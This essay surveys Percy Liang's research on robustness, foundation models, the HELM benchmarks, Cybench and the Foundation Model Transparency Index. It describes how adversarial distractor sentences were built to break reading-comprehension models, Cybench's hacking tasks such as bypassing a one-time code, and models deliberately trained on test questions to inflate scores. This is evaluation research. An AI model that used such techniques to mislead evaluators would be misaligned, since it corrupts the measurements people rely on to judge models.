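# Percy Liang on foundation models, evaluation, transparency and openness

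## Early research and the 2021 report on foundation models

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how to test large AI models, what their makers should disclose about them, and who gets to build them. He received his first degree from MIT in 2004 and his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011. He directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), according to HAI's profile *Percy Liang*. The biography published with his talk *Marin* (2026) lists him as a co-founder of Together AI and Simile AI. Together AI sells services for open models and stands to gain when more people use them, so Liang has a business interest in the openness he argues for.

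A few terms recur throughout his work. A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The standard early example is GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI announced in 2020. *Adaptation* means fitting the trained model to a particular task, for instance by training it further on examples (fine-tuning) or by writing instructions in the prompt. *Homogenization* occurs when many applications are built on the same few models and so share the same flaws.

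Other terms describe how much of a model its makers release. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight* model, though its makers may keep the data and code private. Liang calls a model *open-source* only if it comes with its weights, code and full information about its training data. *Open development* means doing the research in public, including the plans, failed experiments and live training logs, as Liang's current project Marin does.

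### Two studies from 2017

Before GPT-3, Liang spent much of his time on robustness. In *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), an interview with the AI company Imbue, he recalled suspecting that systems with excellent benchmark scores would fail in real use.

Liang helped create one of those benchmarks, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). It holds 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, each answered by a span of words in the paragraph. In 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, while people scored 91.2. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) doubted that this small gap meant the systems were close to being able to read. A system might reach most of that score by looking for words that the question and the paragraph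 share.

To find out, they added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The added sentence looked like an answer to the question but was about something else, so the correct answer stayed the same. A program drafted these sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced names with similar names and adjectives with their opposites, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a fake answer from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park", and used about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed any sentence that still read badly or contradicted the correct answer.

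In one paragraph about the Super Bowl, John Elway is the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a leading system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Across 16 published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That figure is somewhat harsh, because Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept whichever hurt the system most. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same rule, largely because taking the worst of several attempts also captures ordinary mistakes. In a fairer variant that adds one approved sentence at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the 16 systems lost nearly 29 on average, ending at about 46.6. When Jia and Liang no longer required the added text to be grammatical and searched for the most confusing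 string of ten words, average F1 fell to 6.7 across the four systems they tested.

Researchers in computer vision already knew that changing a few pixels, in a way people couldn't see, could change a classifier's output. Jia and Liang found the opposite weakness. The systems they tested were too stable, treating two sentences with different meanings as if they were the same. Average scores on ordinary test questions could hide this, since matching keywords usually gives the right answer.

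The same year, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. The direct way to find out is to delete an example, train the model again and compare, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. They borrowed a shortcut from statistics that estimates, from the finished model alone, how a prediction would shift if one example counted for slightly more. For a training example $z$ and a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, the formula is

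$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $L$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. Reading from the right:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, that is, how fast this loss changes as the parameters move. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and little influence.
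- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves, and so how strongly the data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the example's pull into a movement of the parameters.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the test case. It converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss.

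The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Deleting one of $n$ examples amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})$.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a point $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. At that value the gradient for the point 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1. Extra weight on the point 10 therefore moves $\theta$ at a rate of $-1 \times (-6) = 6$, and deleting the point should move it by $-\frac{1}{4} \times 6 = -1.5$. The formula predicts a new mean of 2.5, while the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

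The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all four points, when only three remain to determine $\theta$. It divides 6 by 4 instead of 3. With 10,000 points, the same error would be one part in 10,000.

In the same example, the gradient of the test loss for a test value of 1 is $4 - 1 = 3$, so the influence is $-3 \times 1 \times (-6) = 18$ and the predicted change in loss is $-4.5$. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of $-4$.

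Koh and Liang checked the method against retraining on images of handwritten digits. They took a digit that a simple classifier had got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the classifier after removing each image in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The method's mathematics assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. This classifier fits both assumptions, but deep networks usually violate them.

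Results on larger networks are mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models without certain facts or grammatical patterns. They found that the examples influence functions pick out are relevant on average but do not always contain the fact or pattern in question. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one leading version of influence functions on a 4-billion-parameter model. It recovered 70% of the relevant documents when a single document taught each fact and 45% when fifty did, though changes to the loss and the scoring raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

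### Why Liang started a center

On the CS224U Podcast in 2022, Liang told his Stanford colleague Chris Potts that he had been "very much a skeptic" of large language models, partly because his adversarial work had shown how badly models could break. GPT-3 changed his mind. It had been trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could answer questions, summarize documents and translate. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had impressed him less. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," he said. He told Imbue that he could have gone on breaking systems, but thought it mattered more to understand them, use them and study their effect on society.

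The center began with Liang half-seriously asking another colleague, Chris Ré, why they shouldn't train a GPT-3 at Stanford. As more people joined the conversation, they decided that copying the model would be impressive but would leave out most of what a university could offer. Companies were driving the field, but Stanford had economists, lawyers, doctors and political philosophers who could study the models without having to sell them. An informal group formed in March 2021 and became CRFM that summer. By June 2022 it had more than 200 members.

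Potts pressed Liang on how independent such a center could be when companies fund universities' research and hire their students. Liang conceded that this was a tough question. He compared the center's approach to how researchers handle software vulnerabilities: they tell the company first, give it time to fix the problem, and go public if it does not.

The 2017 studies concern things that a benchmark score leaves out, such as whether the model understood the passage and which data shaped its answer. Connecting them to Liang's later calls for companies to disclose more is an interpretation that his own statements only partly support. In 2022 he said that his years on adversarial examples had left him pessimistic about firm guarantees for large models. In the same conversation he asked for transparency for a different reason, that outsiders could not see what harm the models did once companies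 had deployed them. In 2024 he connected influence functions to credit and payment. He described a system that could trace predictions to their sources and pay the people who had written them, and said he had worked on this seven years earlier "in a more limited fashion". He also complained about a lack of transparency in that answer, but did not connect the complaint to his earlier work.

### The 2021 report

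In August 2021 the center published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report of some 200 pages by more than 100 people. Liang conceived its framing and structure, and he and Rishi Bommasani led the writing. The contributors did not all share every view in it.

The report defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision at scale, and that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself. For example, a model may learn to predict a word hidden in a sentence. Nobody has to label the data, so the training set can be enormous. The definition isn't limited to language models, and the report counts CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, alongside BERT and GPT-3. The report also notes that the underlying techniques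 were decades old, and that better hardware, the Transformer architecture and far more data had made them powerful.

The report organizes its argument around two ideas, which it traces through thirty years of AI. *Emergence* means that a system's behavior arises from training instead of being designed, and *homogenization* means that the same methods or models are used for many applications. With machine learning, from the 1990s, the way to perform a task emerged from examples, and one learning algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning, after about 2010, the useful features of the data emerged as well, and researchers could reuse the same network architecture. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge, and developers reuse the model itself. For example, GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, which its developers had neither trained it to do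 nor anticipated. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models such as BERT.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" raises concerns about the combination of shared models and emergent abilities. An improvement to a shared model can benefit everything built on it, and a defect can spread in the same way. Because the model's abilities emerge during training, nobody has a full list of its defects beforehand.

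The report also argues that harm depends on much more than the model. It describes a chain from the people who create data, through curation, training and adaptation, to deployment, and notes that different organizations may control each stage. A developer in the middle cannot foresee every use. The report therefore calls for measures that stand in for likely uses, and a commitment to publish them, much as suppliers of metals and plastics publish data sheets. Liang's group later built HELM to test models and the Transparency Index to score companies' disclosures.

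The report also criticized the lack of access to foundation models. OpenAI let only a limited pool of people use GPT-3, through an interface, and had not released even the training data for its predecessor, GPT-2. Academics could still study small models, but some abilities had appeared only in large ones, so universities without enough computing power could not even identify the right questions to study. The report suggested public investment like that in the Hubble Space Telescope.

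### Do shared models fail the same people?

Homogenization was a prediction in 2021, and some of the same authors soon tested it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, with Liang among them, compared how often every system fails the same individual with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

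If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail the same 1% by chance alone. If both actually fail 3%, $H$ is 3.

Sharing training data generally raised this number. On credit and census records, models trained on the same examples tended to fail the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, even though their error rates were nearly identical. The effect of sharing a foundation model was less clear. The team trained systems to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some built on CLIP and others trained from scratch. The systems trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often, the opposite of what the team expected. This may be because those systems had seen only the celebrity photographs and had picked up quirks of that collection.

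How the team adapted the foundation model also mattered. Among the systems built on a foundation model, failures overlapped most for both images and text when the team left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the overlap. These results give some support to the concern raised in the report, but a shared foundation model does not by itself make failures fall on the same people.

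*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Liang, 2026) examined about 4 million real job applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) compares this with an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large firms, which showed no such excess.

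That contrast is suggestive, but weak candidates can expect rejection from many employers whether or not those employers share software. The earlier study also used applications from invented candidates, who probably differed less in quality than real ones do. The hiring study concerns a shared vendor and does not show that the vendor's tools were built on a foundation model.

### The dispute over the name

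The report's title drew as much criticism as its contents. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, told the center's first workshop that the models were "castles in the air". *Response on "Foundation Models"*, his written version, is milder. Malik liked the idea of training a big general model and then fine-tuning it, and had helped pioneer it in vision. He objected to the suggestion that language models could be a template for all AI research. He thought intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models of text lacked that grounding. He wanted universities to back many approaches and leave the favored one to big companies.

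In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longtime critics of deep learning, attacked the word "foundation". Programmers can build a word processor because the operating system beneath it works almost perfectly, but Marcus and Davis saw no comparable reliability in GPT-3. It had continued a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it by saying that the drinker was dead. BERT completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". They added that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database, so they could not convert rupees into Danish kroner. They questioned the choice of so grand a name when the report itself admitted that "we do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation".

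Others suspected that the term was a rebranding. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that a new term would separate the models from earlier criticism of large language models, including the work over which Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru.

Liang told the same outlet that a foundation is only part of a house, and that these were "shaky foundations". He and Bommasani replied more fully that October in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They had picked the name after weeks of debate and a tournament among candidates. They thought "language model" was too narrow and "pretrained model" implied that the interesting part came after pretraining. They avoided "foundational" because it would suggest that the models supply the basic principles of AI, which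 they did not believe. They answered Malik that foundation models could learn from images and video as well as text, and that some already did. They accepted Whittaker's point that a new name might obscure old criticism, but argued that it also made that criticism more important, since faults matter more in something that others build on.

Much of what the critics said about capability is now out of date. Models in 2026 handle negation and arithmetic, and developers routinely connect them to databases and other software. Marcus and Davis can fairly reply that a model connected to a currency table is not working on its own, and that they had asked for such combinations. But they also saw no good reason to expect these models to provide a reliable base for reasoning or communication, and that judgment now looks mistaken. So does Malik's remark that language models had shown their power only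 in "narrow" settings. His view that broad intelligence needs a body is harder to defend now, although success with text and code is weak evidence about robots. Better models do not refute his advice to universities, which was about what to bet on.

The objection about understanding still holds. In an October 2026 experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents had supplied each one. Most standard attribution methods, which use the model's gradients, still failed to find those documents reliably. A keyword search that doesn't use the model did well throughout.

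## HELM and the testing of language models from 2022

The 2021 report called for measures that would indicate how a foundation model was likely to behave in use. By 2022 developers were publishing many test results, but outsiders could compare few of them. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues checked which datasets researchers had used to evaluate more than 40 language models. The original papers on Google's T5 and on a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. For some models, including one from Cohere, the team found no public results.

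Even when developers used the same test, they often ran it differently. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage, some reported accuracy after fine-tuning and others after prompting alone.

Stanford CRFM responded with HELM, short for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper's title. In the launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), the team said it wanted HELM to be "a map for the world of language models" and would keep updating it.

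### Scenarios, metrics and prompts

HELM is a grid. Along one side are *scenarios*, the use cases to test a model on, such as answering exam questions or summarizing news. Along the other are seven metrics:

- accuracy: how often the model's answers are right
- calibration: whether its confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness: how accurate it stays after small changes to the text, such as typos
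- fairness: how accurate it stays after changes such as a switch of dialect
- bias: whether the text it writes favors some social groups or repeats stereotypes
- toxicity: how often it writes abusive text
- efficiency: how much time and computing power it needs

Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy, and separate tests covered matters like toxicity. HELM combines 16 core scenarios with the seven metrics, and the team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Another 26 scenarios, which bring the total to 42, test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

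The team tested 30 models from 12 organizations. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting tests that other researchers had run. HELM raised this to 96.0%. The work cost $38,001 in fees to companies and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time.

Every model received the same simply worded prompts, usually five solved examples followed by the question. The team published all the prompts and model responses so that anyone could check how a score was produced.

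One of the paper's 25 findings was that the format of a prompt can change a model's score. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the team put each possible ending in a separate prompt, without solved examples. When the team listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, after five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

HELM's robustness tests also found a large drop in accuracy for TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. It was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, with a score of 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the team altered the text and counted the worst result. Some of the drop comes from taking the worst of several attempts, as in Jia and Liang's adversarial reading tests.

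Across all the models, though, robustness and fairness correlated closely with accuracy. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller successor, therefore left out the altered texts. It also dropped calibration, because companies no longer gave outsiders access to the probabilities of many newer models. As a result, thirteen months after HELM's launch, its new general leaderboard measured only capability.

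The OPT result also raises a problem for HELM's own method. If different prompts suit different models, using one prompt for all of them favors some models, which the 2022 paper acknowledges is a fundamental difficulty. Letting developers choose their own prompts is hardly better, as Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) illustrates with scores on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the usual five examples in the prompt. Google compared the higher score with a GPT-4 score from the usual method.

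HELM Lite was also strict about format. Chat models sometimes lost marks for giving the right answer in the wrong form, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well. Liang and colleagues defended this strictness by arguing that format matters when a program has to read the answer, but they accepted that it matters little to a human reader. The ranking is therefore a better guide for people building software than for people using a chatbot.

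### Combining the scores

Scenarios use different metrics, so it is not obvious how to turn them into one ranking. HELM Lite used the *mean win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over scenarios. For a model $m$ on a leaderboard of $M$ models and $S$ scenarios,

$$\text{mean win rate}(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on scenario } s}{M-1}$$

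This avoids adding up unlike quantities. Its drawback, which Liang and colleagues pointed out, is that the result depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose three models take two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 | 79 | – | 0.25 |

Without C, A and B each win one test and tie at 0.5. With C included, B wins one of its two comparisons on test 1 and both on test 2, which averages to 0.75. A wins both on test 1 and neither on test 2, so it stays at 0.5. B now leads, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. The method also ignores margins, so A's 40-point win over B on test 1 counts the same as its 2-point loss on test 2.

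Later leaderboards went back to averages. Stanford CRFM (2025) reported mean scores for HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long inputs, and HELM Arabic. A model's mean doesn't change when another model is added, but averaging again combines metrics that aren't directly comparable. On HELM Long Context, scores for summarizing novels range from 0.11 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tasks range from 0.56 to 0.88. That question-answering task can therefore separate models' means by almost five times as much. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarization score but came eighth overall.

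Researchers also extended HELM's design to models that take images as well as text, in *VHELM* (2024), and looked for ways to make testing cheaper. Stanford CRFM described one that borrows a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and predicts a correct answer with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

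If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is higher by 3, the chance is about 95%, and the answer reveals little about its ability. The program therefore keeps choosing questions whose difficulty is close to its current estimate of the model's ability. The researchers worked out the difficulties from the answers of 183 models to more than 78,000 questions.

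HELM's makers had planned to keep it updated, but according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers look after the code as time allows. The leaderboards remain online but will receive no new evaluations.

### Whose opinions models express

Accuracy cannot be measured on questions that have no correct answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, including Liang, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, on subjects from abortion to automation. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them, in the US public as a whole and in 60 demographic groups.

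Their measure accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and everyone in a group strongly agrees. A model that always picks the second answer is one step away out of a possible three, so its similarity to the group is $1 - \frac{1}{3}$, or about 0.67. A model that always strongly disagrees has a similarity of 0.

The gap between the opinions the models expressed and those of the groups was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not close the gap. Some models that companies had tuned with human feedback leaned left. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65.

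The models were from 2023 or earlier, and HELM had already shown how much the format of a multiple-choice question can change a model's answers. So the result is better evidence of how those models answered surveys than of what they would say in a long conversation.

In a TED talk the same year, *A new way to build AI, openly*, Liang objected that a small number of people decide what values AI models have, and suggested a more democratic process. OpinionQA supports part of his objection, since it shows that the models' answers did not match the public's. It does not establish which values a model should have. A model that copied public opinion exactly would also copy the public's prejudices, and where groups disagree, someone still has to decide whether the majority's view becomes the default for everyone. The survey also covers only Americans, while people all over the world use the same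 models.

### Cybench

Most HELM scenarios require a single response. Liang's group also tested models as agents, which take many steps and respond to the results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these "capture the flag" contests, teams find and exploit weaknesses in a system to get a secret piece of text, the flag. In one task, the agent has the source code of a login page. It must find the username and password in the files, then find a bug that lets it get past the one-time code.

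Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Earlier collections had relied on points that organizers assigned before the contest by guessing how hard each task would be. Solving times are observed rather than guessed, but they come from the fastest team, and contests attract different teams, so a solving time of 50 minutes may not indicate the same difficulty in every contest.

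The best of the eight models in the main 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. The agents had one attempt and at most 15 steps, so the results may understate what the models could have done with more time. Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions to give credit for partial progress. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these on average but solved only 10% of the tasks unaided.

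Those results are now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its safety tests. According to *Section 3*, which summarizes the cybersecurity results, the model scored 100% on a subset of 35 Cybench tasks, counting only single attempts. The Cybench team had meant the benchmark to stay relevant for years, but a model reached this score after about 20 months.

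A benchmark cannot rank the best models if they all score close to its maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that this had confused people comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the tests they used were close to the maximum, so those tests did not show that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. For its later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

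By 2026 the Cybench tasks and detailed solutions to them had been public for about two years or longer, and Mythos Preview may have been trained on some of these. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that the model's hacking skill is real, but the Cybench score alone could not have shown that.

### Training on the test

Liang and the same lead author addressed this problem directly in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which defines train-test overlap as the extent to which a test's data appears in a model's training data. Researchers used to control this overlap by splitting a dataset into training and test sets. Now developers choose their own training data and often keep it private, while test designers often publish their questions on the internet, which developers use for training.

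The team checked 30 models. A model passed if its developer had released the training data, or had published overlap figures for the tests it reported and explained how it calculated them. Nine passed, four of which had open data, including a model from Together AI, Liang's own company. The other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had a published analysis or a description of how the developer had filtered out test data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because its report described the method in too little detail, and the remaining 20 had no analysis.

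Liang cited the count in an interview with Air Street Press and called current model evaluation "fundamentally broken". That claim is stronger than the count supports. When a developer gives no overlap figure, readers cannot tell how much a score means, but the score may still be sound. Disclosure does not guarantee a sound score either. GPT-4 passed the check, yet Liang used it as his example of an inflated result. It had solved ten out of ten pre-2021 problems from the programming site Codeforces, but none of the more recent ones.

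Measuring overlap is also difficult. The usual method searches the training data for strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. It misses paraphrased or translated questions, and it can flag harmless stock phrases, such as the standard opening of a law-school admission question.

Changing superficial details of a test may not do much to stop models from relying on memory. One set of questions in HELM Long Context uses novels with the characters' names replaced for this purpose. In a sample that Stanford CRFM printed, a "Mrs Bronwyn" speaks the first line, but the rest of the passage is plainly the opening of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. A model that had memorized the book could still recognize it.

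A developer can get a high score on a public test by training a model on the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) set out to demonstrate this danger by training "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. The study used HELM Lite partly because of its transparency, which lets outsiders check HELM's results but also gives cheaters what they need to fake them.

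Training on *similar* questions is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" because overlap is not always bad, and they say that how well a model generalizes is what ultimately matters. If a company wants a model to answer routine tax questions, training it on thousands of them is good preparation, and a high score on more of them is informative. But that score is weak evidence that the model can reason about an unfamiliar area of law.

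Public tests can still reveal this difference when they include questions from before and after a model's training data ends. The Cybench paper describes a Claude 3 model that, on another hacking benchmark, beat the median human score in a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which came after its training cutoff. The 2023 tasks may have been harder, but that would not easily explain so large a drop. Such comparisons need a steady supply of new questions, which costs money and makes it harder to track progress over the years. Secret tests avoid leaks but require everyone to trust the organization that holds the questions.

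Low scores on public tests also remain informative, because a model that had seen the questions would normally score higher. In one public task on HELM Long Context, models had to find a particular reply in a long conversation and repeat it with a short code in front. An ordinary computer program could do this easily, but the best model score in September 2025 was 0.256 out of 1.

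## The Transparency Index and Liang's views on regulation from 2023

Secrecy about train-test overlap was part of a broader change that bothered Liang. About a year after ChatGPT came out, Liang wrote in *Transparency for Foundation Models* that researchers had routinely published their papers, code and datasets for much of the 2010s, but that transparency had declined over the previous three years. The public knew very little about which data companies had used to train GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, who had created it and under what working conditions, or how people were using the models. "Without transparency, there is no accountability," he wrote, and he pointed to the problems that secrecy had caused with social media.

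In 2024 he gave Air Street Press two main reasons why labs withheld information about their models. The leading models were becoming about equally good, so labs did not want to lose any advantage by describing their data or designs. Companies also wanted to avoid lawsuits like the one between The New York Times and OpenAI, so staying silent about their data made sense in the short term.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) quote Google's explanation that disclosing figures for training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, could give competitors an idea of its approach. They also think copyright suits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion.

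### How the index works

Researchers at CRFM, Princeton and MIT launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, and Liang has co-authored all three editions. It scores each company from 0 to 100 on its most important model, with one point for each *transparency indicator*, a question that the company either answers adequately or does not. The 2025 indicators fall into three domains:

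- upstream (34 indicators): what went into the model, such as its data, the pay of data workers, and computing power
- model (30 indicators): the model's design, abilities, risks and release
- downstream (36 indicators): who uses the model and for what, which uses the company forbids, and how it handles problems after release

For the first edition, the team searched the web for evidence. Since 2024 it has asked companies to submit reports that address all 100 indicators. In 2025 it approached 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents that its members and an AI agent found.

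Two team members score every answer separately and discuss any differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies then see their scores and can contest them by clarifying an answer or disclosing more. This stage raised the average score by 9.7 points in 2025, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

The first indicator in 2025 reads: "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" To earn the point, a company must say whether it used existing public datasets, crawled the web, used data from its own products, licensed data, had people create it, generated it with models, or used another method. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's answer for its o3 model is a sentence from the model's system card. According to that sentence, the data included public information from the internet, information OpenAI accessed through partners, and information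 that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate".

OpenAI scored 0 because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. That score is strict, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether OpenAI paid for licenses or trained on text written by other models. IBM, which names four of the listed methods in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, scored 1.

A company with less to disclose can earn some points more easily. IBM earned five points by stating that it had used no newly created human data and no data from its customers' prompts. To earn one of those points, a company that hires people to create data must either give details of their pay, location and protections or admit that it does not know them.

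### Comparing the three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

CRFM had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026.

Changes in the index, as well as in companies' openness, may explain why average scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. The 2024 edition kept the same indicators but let companies add information they had never published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that companies added such information for 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the 21-point rise. Companies did become more transparent, since the team published their reports, but the search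 method used in 2023 might not have found the same improvement.

In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. Many indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies scored also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Among the nine companies in both, the average score fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Stricter indicators may explain some or all of that 6-point drop. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report and switched its main model from open-weight to closed.

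Comparing a company's answers on the same subject gives better evidence. In several cases, Wan and colleagues found that a company had withheld details in 2025 that it had disclosed about an earlier model:

- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. In 2025 it named no provider, although nine of the 13 companies did.
- AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, its training compute, its energy use and its carbon emissions. It withheld all four in 2025.
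- Meta had given both the type and the number of chips it used. For Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number, and it published no technical report.

IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed more than before. Both even published what their models had cost to build. IBM said one of its Granite models cost $10 million.

Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that a company's priorities largely determine how much it discloses. IBM shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers. But it sells to businesses that want assurances about data, and it trained that Granite model with less than a tenth of the compute at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. A lab with one of the best models has more to lose by disclosing, which fits Liang's explanation. Wan and colleagues also found that companies disclosed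 the least about compute for the models that probably used the most of it.

### The EleutherAI critique

Days after the launch, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published a long critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models. They argued that the index measured how well companies document commercial products, not how open they are. All four had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, or belonged to institutions that had. The index gave BLOOM-Z a score of 53, which the critics recalculated as 85 after making what they considered corrections.

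The critics argued that many indicators only make sense for a company that runs a model as a service. One example was whether a company explains its decisions when it enforces its rules against users. They said a research group that posts a model online for anyone to download cannot know how many people it affects, and that monitoring them would breach their trust. They counted more than ten indicators that could not apply to BLOOM-Z.

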